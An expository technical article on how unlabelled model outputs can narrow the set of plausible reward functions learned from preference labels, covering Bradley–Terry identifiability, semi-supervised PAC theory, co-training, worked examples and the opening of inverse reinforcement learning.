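# How unlabelled model outputs narrow the set of plausible reward functions

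## What preference labels leave undecided, and what unlabelled outputs can add

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. To provide the human judgements, a person usually reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. This judgement is called a preference label.

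Outputs are much easier to produce than labels, which take human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and made several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, but these labels covered less than 1% of what the agents did. The rest was unlabelled output, meaning responses or trajectories (sequences of an agent's observations and actions) that nobody had judged.

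Under the standard statistical model, even a large number of unlabelled outputs does not narrow the set of plausible reward functions unless we add an assumption that connects the outputs with the reward.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score that a reward function $r$ gives to a response. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

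$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. To fit a reward model to $n$ labels, one looks for the function that minimises the loss

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

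where $y_i^+$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_i^-$ the one that the labeller rejected. A one-point lead for the preferred response adds 0.31 to the loss, and a one-point lead for the rejected response adds 1.31. Labellers do slip, so Christiano and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Otherwise a single careless answer about two very unequal clips would drag the whole fit towards it.

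The *consistent set* contains every reward function that agrees with the labels collected so far, within a stated tolerance. For example, it could include every function whose loss is within a fixed amount of the lowest achievable loss. The set is usually very large.

### What the labels leave open

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every response to one prompt and subtracting two from every response to another changes none of the probabilities. In general, no label can distinguish $r(x,y)$ from $r(x,y) + f(x)$, whatever the function $f$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training language models on preference labels without a separate reward model, treats all such functions as one equivalence class. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the accompanying lemma that all functions in a class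 lead to the same best policy (the rule by which a model chooses its outputs) under the usual training objective, which penalises drift from a reference model.

The shift is therefore harmless for choosing among responses to one prompt, but not for comparing scores across prompts or setting a minimum score for release. A label on two answers to a medical question records which is better, but both may be dangerous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the ambiguity more than a technicality.

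Preference labels also constrain the scale of a reward function only weakly. If a reward function ranks every labelled pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by ten lowers the loss further without changing any ranking. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that picking good responses requires only the correct ranking, so any strictly increasing transformation of the right reward would work. Ambiguity in the reward therefore matters for this purpose only when it affects the order of responses.

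Preference labels leave much undecided. Five labels on ten responses to one prompt, with each response in exactly one pair, are consistent with $10!/2^5$, or 113,400, complete rankings. Sun and colleagues note that language-model datasets are often similarly sparse, with only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ prompt-response pairs, while estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. They contrast this with a public chatbot arena that compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times.

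Adding labels does not help if they cover only the same kinds of pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition for a fixed list of items: the comparisons must link all the items into one connected network before the scores are determined up to a single constant. If labellers compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the labels do not determine how a poem scores against a program. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the matching result for unlimited data. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, minimising the loss recovers the correct preference probabilities on almost every pair that the data distribution compares, but the guarantee does not cover other pairs.

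A reward model still scores responses that no labeller has seen, because a neural network computes the scores from features of the text, and similar features tend to get similar scores. The choice of network therefore partly determines the scores that the labels leave undecided. Pukdee and colleagues measure how much with a quantity they call connectivity. It is the lowest ratio, over any two reward functions the network could express, of their disagreement on the labelled pairs to their disagreement on the outputs of interest. When connectivity is near zero, two functions can agree on almost all the labelled pairs but still disagree on the outputs of interest.

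To test this on real data, they trained four reward models, each a linear scoring layer on the embeddings (numerical summaries of text) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model used 10,000 preference pairs from a different dataset, and all four were tested on the same examples from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, whose comparisons lean towards safety, to 82.2% for the one trained on UltraFeedback itself. Since the models had equal numbers of labels, the eight-point gap reflects which comparisons were labelled. Connectivity explains only some of this difference. PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet the model trained on it scored slightly higher. The test labels also came from another reward model rather than from people.

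In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, and they work out which ones for several kinds of feedback. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and finds even more ambiguity. It lets a labeller's answer also depend on how much attention a pair received and on a default answer. Any candidate reward can then reproduce the observed probabilities exactly, given some choice of defaults. Neither a bigger network nor more labels of the same kind would remove this ambiguity.

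### Why an unlabelled pair leaves the likelihood unchanged

Suppose that a language model writes two more responses and nobody compares them. Had someone done so, the label would have gone one way or the other. The standard treatment of a missing observation is to add up the probabilities of the values that it could have taken. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores under some reward function, the sum is

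$$\sigma(d) + \sigma(-d) = 1.$$

When a pair has no label, its likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible labels. If the two outputs have equal scores, this is 0.5 + 0.5, and if one leads by three points, it is about 0.95 + 0.05. The sum is 1 under every reward function, so any number of unlabelled pairs adds $\log 1 = 0$ per pair to the log-likelihood.

That deals with the missing label. The responses themselves might still be informative, since perhaps the mere fact that the model wrote *these* responses favours some reward functions over others. Bayes' rule gives the condition. With $D$ for the labels and $U$ for the unlabelled outputs,

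$$P(r \mid D, U) \propto P(r)\, P(D \mid r)\, P(U \mid r).$$

If the process that generated the outputs does not depend on $r$, then $P(U \mid r)$ is the same for every reward function and cancels in Bayes' rule. The outputs therefore do not change the posterior, meaning one's beliefs about the reward after seeing the data.

Liang, Mukherjee and West (2007), in *The Use of Unlabeled Data in Predictive Modeling*, consider a model in which one set of parameters governs how labels depend on inputs and another governs the inputs. If the two sets are independent before seeing the data, they remain independent afterwards, so unlabelled inputs are informative only about the second set. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, trace this argument back to Seeger in 2000. *Generative vs. Discriminative modeling under the lens of uncertainty quantification* (2024)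 explains that a generative model can learn from unlabelled inputs because it describes how the inputs arise, while a discriminative model cannot because it describes only labels given inputs. The Bradley–Terry model is discriminative, so it cannot learn from unlabelled outputs.

Mey and Loog point out that a predictor's overall error depends on which inputs it receives, even when the inputs carry no information about the labels. Unlabelled responses can therefore show where a reward model most needs to be accurate.

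The argument also assumes that nobody selected the pairs based on how people judged them. Ganev and Aitchison (2020), in *Semi-supervised learning objectives as log-likelihoods in a generative model of data curation*, first derive the null result for image classifiers and then show how selection overturns it. Their example is an image dataset that includes a picture only if several annotators agree on what it depicts. If preference pairs were filtered the same way, with three annotators who must all agree, a pair on which people split evenly would pass 25% of the time, and a pair on which they split nine to one would pass 73% of the time. A pair's presence in the dataset would then be evidence of a wide gap in reward between its two outputs, even with the label deleted.

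In this setting, Ganev and Aitchison can justify two popular techniques as approximations to a real likelihood. Pseudo-labelling treats a model's own label for an unlabelled item as if a human had given it, and the other technique pushes the model towards confident predictions. On matched sets of galaxy images, they found that unlabelled data helped much more when the images were curated. Raw samples from a language model are not curated in this way, so anyone who uses these techniques on them needs another reason to expect wide gaps.

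### Two assumptions that make outputs count

One way to make unlabelled outputs informative is to assume that the intended reward, the function that would express what the labellers want, has some structure on the outputs. It might separate outputs by wide gaps, so that few pairs are nearly tied, though this is meaningful only once the scale of the scores is fixed. It might be smooth, giving similar scores to similar outputs or to outputs in the same cluster. Or it might be coherent, giving consistent scores to related outputs, so that a statement and its negation do not both score as true. In Bayesian terms, the prior over rewards then depends on the distribution of outputs, so the independence assumption behind the null result no longer holds.

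The other option is to assume that the outputs come from something that was already optimising a reward. Then $P(U \mid r)$ varies with $r$, because different rewards would have produced different behaviour, and one can try to infer the reward from the model's behaviour. Mey and Loog describe a causal version of the same contrast, due to Schölkopf and colleagues. The distribution of inputs can hold information about the rule linking inputs to labels if the label causes the input, but not if the input causes the label. When a rater judges a finished response, the input causes the label. But if earlier training shaped the model to please its raters, the situation looks more like the label causing the input, since the raters' standards helped to produce the response.

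Either assumption gives a *compatibility* score, which measures how well a reward function fits that assumption on the unlabelled outputs. The *compatible set* contains the reward functions that score above a chosen level. The *remaining set* contains the compatible reward functions that are also consistent with the labels. Because the score doesn't depend on labels, it can rule out reward functions before any labels are collected.

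If a labeller prefers a long, correct answer to a short, wrong one, a reward for correctness and a reward for length both fit that label. A thousand unlabelled answers can help choose between them if we assume that the intended reward sorts outputs into distinct groups with little in between. If each answer is plainly right or wrong while lengths vary by small steps, this assumption rules out the reward for length. But if the model writes either one line or a full page, and its answers earn partial credit in small steps, the same assumption rules out the reward for correctness, regardless of which one the labeller wants.

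There is no general theoretical guarantee against this. Mey and Loog warn that unlabelled data can make predictions worse when the assumption is false. They also report a result by Krijthe and Loog that, for a broad family of discriminative classifiers and under mild conditions, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled points on which a learner that used them does worse than one that ignored them. But they also cite a constructed case in which the input distribution fully determines the best classifier, so a learner that knows the distribution makes no avoidable errors. Whether unlabelled data helps depends on whether the assumption is true of the task.

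Unlabelled outputs can also help researchers choose what to label next. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same labels, used each to predict the preferred output in many unlabelled pairs, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. People's labels then helped decide between the candidate rewards. This method requires no assumption about what the intended reward looks like, but it eliminates no reward function until people label the selected pairs.

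### The first experiment

The problem entered AI safety research with Paul Christiano's 2016 post *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. It describes an agent that must learn from all its episodes (complete runs of a task) but receives true feedback on only a few, because that feedback is expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth* explains that his work in this area is motivated by people's need to measure how well machines do what humans want, even once the machines surpass human intelligence.

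Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to Christiano and to Amodei and colleagues, and test a version of it in simulation. Their agents received rewards in some settings and none in others. For example, a cheetah-like robot was rewarded for jumping a 0.2-metre wall but had to learn to clear a 0.5-metre one without rewards.

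The method first uses ordinary reinforcement learning in settings where the reward is available and stores the resulting runs. A second policy then acts in the settings without reward. The algorithm fits a reward function that scores the stored runs highly relative to all the runs sampled so far, trains the second policy on that function, and repeats. The fitting step uses the optimisation assumption, under which a run $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$. The agent's earlier successes replace expert demonstrations. The runs without reward contribute to the normalising constant as alternatives that a good reward function should rate lower.

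Finn and colleagues measured success over a range of conditions that included both kinds of setting:

| Task | Trained only where reward was available | Finn and colleagues' method | Given the true reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link arm, varying mass | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Two-link arm, target seen in an image | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah-like robot, wall jump | 56% | 79% | 86% |

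Using the unlabelled experience improved on the first policy in all four tasks. The more obvious approach, fitting a reward model to the known rewards and applying it unchanged in the new settings, reached 29% on the obstacle task, 60% on the arm with varying mass and 73% on the wall jump.

On two tasks, however, the learned reward outperformed the true one. Finn and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it guided the learner more steadily towards success. If so, the success rates reflect how easy a reward is to optimise as well as how accurate it is, and they do not show whether the unlabelled runs brought the learned reward closer to the intended one. The setting was also favourable, because the agents could collect as much rewarded experience as they liked in the easier conditions, whereas a reward model for a language model may have only a few hundred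 comparisons.

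## Theory: discarding reward functions that fit the outputs badly

Finn and colleagues assumed that an optimiser had produced the unlabelled runs. The alternative is to assume that the intended reward has some structure on the outputs. Balcan and Blum proposed a general theory of this approach, for classifiers rather than reward models, in *A PAC-Style Model for Learning from Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2005). The fuller version, *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2009), works out how many labelled and unlabelled examples a learner needs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the goal is to guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's error is at most $\epsilon$.

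### Measuring compatibility without labels

Standard PAC theory starts from a class $C$ of candidate functions, or hypotheses, and a distribution $D$ of inputs. It assumes nothing about how the right hypothesis relates to $D$, so even perfect knowledge of the inputs excludes no candidate. Balcan and Blum add a compatibility function $\chi(h,x)$, which takes a hypothesis $h$ and a single input $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. The compatibility of $h$ is the average of this number over the distribution, and a sample of $m$ unlabelled inputs gives an estimate of it:

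$$\chi(h,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\chi(h,x)], \qquad \hat\chi(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\chi(h,x_j).$$

Balcan and Blum call $1-\chi(h,D)$ the unlabelled error rate. It is like an ordinary error rate, but computing it requires no labels. For example, suppose we believe that the boundary between two classes should lie far from the data. We can set $\chi(h,x)=1$ if $x$ is farther than some distance $\gamma$ from the boundary of $h$, and 0 otherwise. The unlabelled error rate is then the share of inputs within $\gamma$ of the boundary.

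Compatibility must be an average over single inputs, which rules out some natural definitions, such as scoring a boundary by the widest empty gap around it. That score cannot be estimated from a small sample, which would not reveal whether a gap is empty or holds a billionth of the data.

A few inputs are enough to estimate the compatibility of one hypothesis, but the learner compares all the hypotheses on the same sample and keeps the ones that look best. With many candidates, some bad ones will look good by luck. A hypothesis that is incompatible with 10% of inputs has a 4% chance of looking perfectly compatible on 30 inputs, since $0.9^{30}\approx 0.04$, so about 42,000 out of a million such hypotheses will pass. On 176 inputs, the chance for each falls to about one in a hundred million, and the chance that any of the million passes is below 1%. The sample therefore has to be large enough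 for the estimates to hold for all hypotheses at once.

### How many labels a compatible set saves

Balcan and Blum write only about classifiers, and the translation to rewards that follows is not theirs. An input becomes a prompt with two responses, $(x,y,y')$. A hypothesis becomes the ordering that a reward function $r$ induces on such pairs:

$$h_r(x,y,y') = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r(x,y) > r(x,y'),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

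The error of $r$ is the share of pairs it orders differently from the labeller. Reward functions with the same ordering count as one hypothesis, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not create a new one. If $\chi$ depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their direction, each ordering needs one representative reward function with a fixed scale.

The simplest theorem covers a finite class. Suppose that some ordering in $C$ matches the labeller on every pair and is compatible with every output. Write $C_\chi(\epsilon)$ for the orderings whose unlabelled error rate is at most $\epsilon$. Then it is enough to have

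$$m_u = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln|C| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right] \quad\text{and}\quad m_l = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln|C_\chi(\epsilon)| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right]$$

unlabelled and labelled pairs respectively. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every ordering that fits all the labels and is compatible with all the unlabelled pairs has error at most $\epsilon$. The proof applies the argument about lucky hypotheses twice. The unlabelled pairs eliminate every ordering with an unlabelled error rate above $\epsilon$, and the labels then have to eliminate only the inaccurate orderings among the survivors.

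With an error of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and a million candidate orderings, the formula gives 176 labels if compatibility excludes none of the orderings. (The bound for a learner that ignores unlabelled pairs is 169, because it doesn't have to allow for an unrepresentative sample of them.) If 176 unlabelled pairs cut the million orderings to a thousand, 106 labels suffice.

Discarding 99.9% of the candidates reduces the number of labels needed by only 40%, because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each tenfold reduction in the compatible set saves about 23 labels at this error level. If only one ordering remained, the formula would still give 37 labels, even though under the theorem's assumptions that ordering must be the right one. Those 37 labels are useful if the assumptions are in doubt, because an ordering with an error above 0.1 has only a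 2% chance of matching all of them. Balcan and Blum likewise say that anyone who only hopes the compatibility assumption is true needs about $1/\epsilon$ extra labels to validate the result.

The intended reward will rarely be compatible with every output. If its unlabelled error rate is $t$, Balcan and Blum's next theorem replaces $C_\chi(\epsilon)$ with the larger set $C_\chi(t+2\epsilon)$ in the formula for the number of labels needed. The learner also has to estimate unlabelled error rates instead of only checking whether they are zero, so the number of unlabelled pairs needed rises from 176 to about 3,640.

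Learning from inconsistent labellers takes many more labels, because there may be no ordering that fits all their labels. The bound for this case has $\epsilon^2$ instead of $\epsilon$ in the denominator. In the same example, the bound is about 15,100 labels for a million orderings and 9,600 for a thousand. It guarantees only that the error is within 0.2 of that of the best sufficiently compatible ordering. These are worst-case bounds, so real tasks may need far fewer labels.

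A neural network can express infinitely many reward functions, so counting them is no use. To bound the size of the unlabelled sample, Balcan and Blum instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. They apply it to the functions $\chi(h,\cdot)$ rather than the hypotheses themselves, so an intricate compatibility function can require a very large unlabelled sample even if the hypotheses are simple cut-offs on a line. A sample that large is acceptable when outputs are easy to generate.

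The number of labels needed depends on how many different ways the surviving hypotheses can divide the data. Suppose the data form two well-separated blobs and the boundary must not pass near any data point. Infinitely many straight lines satisfy this, but they divide the data in only four ways, since each blob is either all positive or all negative. The number of labels needed is then of order $1/\epsilon$. If the data have no gaps, the assumption cannot reduce the number of labels in this way, even if it is true.

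### A worked example with accuracy and length

Suppose that a reward depends only on a response's accuracy and its length, each in some fixed unit:

$$r_\theta = \cos\theta \times \text{accuracy} + \sin\theta \times \text{length}.$$

At $\theta=0°$ the reward depends only on accuracy, and at $90°$ only on length. Beyond $90°$ it penalises accuracy. Suppose a labeller prefers a response that is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the alternative. This label fits every angle at which $\cos\theta+\sin\theta>0$, which is the 180° range from $-45°$ to $135°$, so it eliminates the other half of the circle.

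Now a model writes a large number of pairs that nobody labels. In each pair, one response is about 0.1 units more accurate than the other and 2 units longer. We assume that the intended reward separates outputs clearly, so we demand a score gap of at least 1:

$$|0.1\cos\theta + 2\sin\theta| \ge 1.$$

About 120° of the 180° satisfy this condition:

| Angle | What the reward favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
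| −45° to −33° | Accurate, short responses | Kept |
| −33° to 27° | Accuracy, with a smaller weight on length in either direction | Discarded |
| 27° to 90° | Accurate, long responses | Kept |
| 90° to 135° | Inaccurate, long responses | Kept |

The unlabelled pairs have removed a third of the candidates, including the accuracy-only reward, whose gap is just 0.1. If the labeller cares only about accuracy, the correct reward has been eliminated. Rewards that penalise accuracy remain if they put enough weight on length, because the model's responses differ mostly in length and any reward that responds strongly to length produces wide gaps. Rewards that favour longer responses made up 75% of the angles that fitted the label and make up 90% of those that remain.

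In a case this small, further labels can expose the mistake. A labeller who wants only accuracy will prefer a response that is one unit more accurate and three units shorter, which rules out every angle above 18°. They will also prefer one that is one unit more accurate and two units longer, which rules out every angle below −27°. No compatible reward fits all three labels. But in a richer class of reward functions, a compatible but wrong reward might well fit them all.

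### Why a confidence criterion needs a fixed scale

The example implicitly fixed the scale of the reward, because the squares of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ always add up to 1. Without that restriction, we could multiply the accuracy-only reward by ten. Its gap on the unlabelled pairs would rise from 0.1 to 1, so it would pass, although it would still order every pair the same way. With a large enough multiplier, every angle would pass except the two at which the unlabelled responses tie.

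The same thing happens if we define compatibility as confidence under the Bradley–Terry model. A score gap of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62 that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Multiplying the reward by ten raises the gap to 5 and the probability to 0.99. If a training method penalises uncertain predictions on unlabelled pairs, the reward model can therefore reduce the penalty by enlarging all its scores, without learning anything about which response is better.

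Anyone using such a criterion must therefore fix the scale first. For linear classifiers, Balcan and Blum measure the distance from a point to the boundary, which does not change when we multiply all the weights by the same number. In one theorem they also divide by the length of the input vector. The reward version would divide the score gap by the length of the weight vector and the length of the difference between the two responses' feature vectors.

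This removes the overall scale, but the result still depends on the units of the features. In the example, the accuracy-only reward has a normalised gap of $0.1/\sqrt{0.1^2+2^2}$, or about 0.05. If we measured length in a unit twenty times as large, the same two responses would differ by (0.1, 0.1), and the normalised gap would be about 0.71. A threshold of one half would discard the accuracy-only reward in the first case and keep it in the second. A language model's embeddings have no obviously correct unit, so the choice of normalisation is part of the assumption about the intended reward.

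### Agreement between two views

Another notion of compatibility avoids the scale problem because it depends only on orderings. Blum and Mitchell introduced it in 1998 as co-training, using web pages as the example. One classifier uses the words on a page, and another uses the words in the links that point to it. If either kind of text is enough to recognise a professor's home page, two correct classifiers will agree on every page, so unlabelled pages can rule out pairs that often disagree. In Balcan and Blum's notation, $\chi$ is 1 where the two classifiers agree and 0 where they do not.

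In reward learning, the two views of an answer to a coding question might be its written explanation and its program. One reward function would score only the explanation, and the other only the program. The two functions are compatible to the extent that they give the same response the higher score in unlabelled pairs.

Agreement is strong evidence if the views are independent given the label. In the coding example, once we know which answer is better, we can learn nothing more about the programs from the explanations. Suppose one reward function picks the better answer with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$. They disagree on a share $a(1-b)+(1-a)b$ of the pairs. If both are right 90% of the time, they disagree on 18%. They agree on everything only if both are always right or both are always wrong.

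Balcan and Blum prove the corresponding result for classifiers, where four kinds of hypothesis survive: the correct one, its opposite, "always yes" and "always no". An ordering cannot always rank the first response higher, because swapping the two responses must reverse the ranking. Only the correct ordering and its reverse therefore survive, and a single label can be enough to tell them apart. Balcan and Blum show that one label is enough for classifiers if the target is fully compatible and the unlabelled sample is large enough.

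But independence is a strong condition. If some answers have both a longer explanation and a longer program, a reward for long explanations and a reward for long programs will often agree, even when length has nothing to do with quality. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, describe how later work weakened the condition. Abney showed that some dependence between the views is acceptable, and Balcan and colleagues replaced independence with a weaker property of the distribution, called expansion, as long as each view supports a sufficiently reliable classifier.

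Mey and Loog describe a bound by Sridharan and Kakade for views that are individually incomplete. It depends on how much information each view adds about the label once the other is known. If that amount is at most $\epsilon_{\text{info}}$ in both directions, the bound on the error contains an extra term of $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{info}}}$. An $\epsilon_{\text{info}}$ of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound, and more labels do not reduce this term.

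In co-training as Blum and Mitchell ran it, each classifier assigns pseudo-labels to some unlabelled items, and the other trains on them. Wang and Zhou analyse a version that also works with a single view, as long as the two classifiers differ in some other way, such as their learning algorithm. They prove that the bound on a classifier's error falls below its initial error if the two classifiers disagree enough relative to their errors. Disagreement matters because classifiers that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. If both start with an error of 20%, for instance, the guarantee requires the retrained first classifier to disagree with the original second one on more than 30% of items after one round.

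In practice, each classifier usually labels the items it is most confident about. Wang and Zhou point out that this isn't guaranteed to be better than choosing items at random, since confidence may be a poor guide to correctness. Their bounds therefore assume random selection.

### Smaller constants and faster rates

With $n$ noisy labels, the gap between the learned classifier and the best one in the class typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels. Mey and Loog classify Balcan and Blum's framework as one in which unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed only by a constant factor, roughly the ratio between the VC dimensions of the full class and the compatible set. A learner that uses compatibility may need a tenth of the labels to reach a given gap, but it will still need four times as many to halve it.

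Without any assumption that connects inputs to labels, knowing the distribution of inputs can reduce the number of labels needed by very little. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) considers a learner that knows this distribution perfectly and has to find a cut-off on a line, such as the score above which an answer is acceptable. In the noise-free case, a learner without this knowledge needs at most $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ labels, or 30 for an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The informed learner needs at most 19, because once the labels have confined the cut-off to an interval, it can choose the point that divides the inputs in that interval equally.

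Ben-David and colleagues also prove that, for small errors, no informed learner can do much better than half the uninformed bound. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, provided it is smooth, because we can stretch and squeeze the line until the inputs are evenly spread, and each cut-off will still be a cut-off. Clusters in the data therefore don't help here unless we also assume something about how they relate to the labels.

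They conjectured that the saving is never more than a constant that depends on the hypothesis class. Mey and Loog report what became of this conjecture:

- For noise-free labels, Darnstädt and colleagues proved a close variant in 2013. It applies to classes that contain the "always yes" and "always no" classifiers, and it allows the ordinary learner twice the error. In a finite class, that learner needs at most on the order of $\ln|C|$ times as many labels, and $\ln|C|$ is about 14 for a million hypotheses.
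- Golovnev and colleagues showed in 2019 that the factor can grow without limit as the class becomes richer. They also showed that if every possible labelling of a finite set of inputs is allowed, there is essentially no saving at all, since labels on some inputs then reveal nothing about the others.
- For some classes with infinite VC dimension, the conjecture is false. Darnstädt and colleagues constructed a class that no learner can learn from labels alone but that becomes learnable once the learner knows the distribution of inputs.

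Mey and Loog's survey, from 2020, lists the corresponding question for noisy labels as open.

Mey and Loog illustrate the infinite case with an example adapted from Niyogi. The data lie on a closed curve in the plane, with one part positive and the rest negative. If we know the curve, we only need to find the two points where the label changes. Otherwise, the curve could wind through the plane in any way, and no fixed number of labels is enough for every possible curve.

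Faster rates require stronger assumptions. Suppose we know that the outputs fall into clusters and that the best label is the same throughout each cluster. The learner then needs only a majority vote in each one. Rigollet's 2007 analysis, as Mey and Loog present it, bounds the expected excess error by

$$2\sum_i \delta_i\, e^{-n\delta_i^2/2},$$

where $\delta_i$ combines the size of cluster $i$ with how one-sided its labels are. With two equal clusters in which 90% of labels point the same way, each $\delta_i$ is 0.4, and 100 labels bring the bound down to about 0.0005. If the labels split 55 to 45, each $\delta_i$ is only 0.05 and the bound is 0.18. That is worse than useless, because even choosing the wrong label in both clusters would cost only 0.1.

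The exponential rate depends on how far people agree as well as on the clusters. Mey and Loog note that Balcan and Blum's compatibility function $\chi$ cannot express an assumption about agreement, because such an assumption concerns the labels and $\chi$ depends only on inputs and hypotheses. Assuming agreement is restrictive for preference data, since labellers split evenly on close comparisons. The clusters also have to be estimated from a finite sample, and to keep the exponential rate, the number of unlabelled outputs must grow exponentially with the number of labels.

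Unlabelled data can also fail to help. Mey and Loog describe work by Singh and colleagues in which unlabelled data improve the convergence rate only when the distance between clusters is intermediate. When the clusters are far apart, a few labelled examples are enough to reveal them, and when they are too close together, even the unlabelled sample does not reveal them.

### When the compatibility assumption is wrong

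A compatibility function shrinks the set of candidate reward functions, so the result depends less on which labels the learner happened to receive. This lowers variance, but a compatibility function that does not suit the task also introduces bias by steering the learner away from good solutions. More labels reduce variance, but they cannot restore a reward function that the learner has already discarded.

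Ben-David and colleagues show that assuming the boundary lies where inputs are rarest can increase error, even when the data look ideal for that assumption. They draw the negative examples from one bell curve and the positive examples from another. In one example, where the curves have different widths, the boundary at the rarest inputs has an error of about 21%, compared with 17% for the best cut-off. In another, with simple sloping densities, the error is about twice the minimum. When two curves of equal width lie close together, their sum has a single peak and the best cut-off is exactly at that peak, so a reward model that avoids near-ties would move its boundary away from the best cut-off.

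They also prove that if the right hypothesis differs from every compatible one on more than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, a learner restricted to the compatible set has an error above $\epsilon$ however many labels it receives. Ben-David and colleagues complain that the common assumptions come with no reliable way to check whether they hold for a given task.

Even if the assumption is true, pruning a class of functions cannot help a learner find a target that was never in the class, as McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2016) observe in *A Modular Theory of Feature Learning*. If the labeller wants honesty but the class contains only rewards built from accuracy and length, the learner cannot find the right reward by pruning, however many unlabelled outputs it has. Unlabelled data can still help by supplying new features, which changes the class instead of pruning it.

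Balcan and Blum show that a common alternative to a strict threshold, adding a penalty for incompatibility to the loss on the labels, can also fail. Suppose one hypothesis has an unlabelled error rate of 0 but gets half the labels wrong, and a second has an unlabelled error rate of 0.5 and gets 10% of the labels wrong. All the others have an unlabelled error rate of 0.6, and there are so many that some fit every label by chance. The second hypothesis is the sensible choice. To prefer it to the first, the learner must give the penalty a weight of at most 0.8, but to prefer it to those that fit every label by chance, the weight must be at least 1, so no weight works. The learner needs to know how many hypotheses are at least as compatible as a given one, which it cannot tell from the unlabelled error rate alone.

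Balcan and Blum's own remedy is to rank hypotheses by compatibility without discarding any. A learner can trust a hypothesis that fits all the labels if it ranks high enough, and with more labels it can trust hypotheses further down the list. Lecture slides from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago connect this with Occam's razor, because unlabelled data improve our notion of which hypotheses are simpler.

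To guard against a bad compatibility ranking, the learner can interleave it with a ranking made before seeing any outputs. Each hypothesis's position in the combined list is then at most twice its better position in the two original lists. Suppose the intended reward is 1,000th on the earlier list but 900,000th by compatibility. At an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the learner needs 100 labels with the earlier list alone, 168 with the compatibility list alone, and 106 with the interleaved list. The wrong assumption about compatibility therefore adds six labels compared with using the earlier list alone. This guarantee requires noise-free labels and an explicit ranking of the hypotheses, and a large neural network can express far too many reward functions for anyone to list.

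## Theory: treating outputs as the product of optimisation

A model's outputs can serve as evidence about the reward it was trained to maximise. If a model trained for high scores keeps writing short answers, a reward for brevity explains its behaviour better than a reward for length. Balcan and Blum's compatibility functions do not use this evidence, because they ignore how the inputs were produced. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour, and Finn and colleagues' experiment was an example.

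### The gap between observed and best possible behaviour

A policy's return $J^\pi(r)$ is the total reward that it collects on average under a reward function $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest return that any policy could achieve. Suppose that we observe a policy $\pi_E$, known in this literature as the expert, and assume that it is optimal for the reward behind it. That reward must then belong to the *feasible reward set*:

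$$\mathcal{F}(\pi_E) = \{\, r : J^{\pi_E}(r) = J^*(r) \,\}.$$

The set always contains the reward function that scores every action zero, since every policy is optimal for it. The set usually contains infinitely many others, even if we know the expert's policy exactly.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, replace this yes-or-no test with a graded one. They measure how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under a candidate reward:

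$$\bar{C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r).$$

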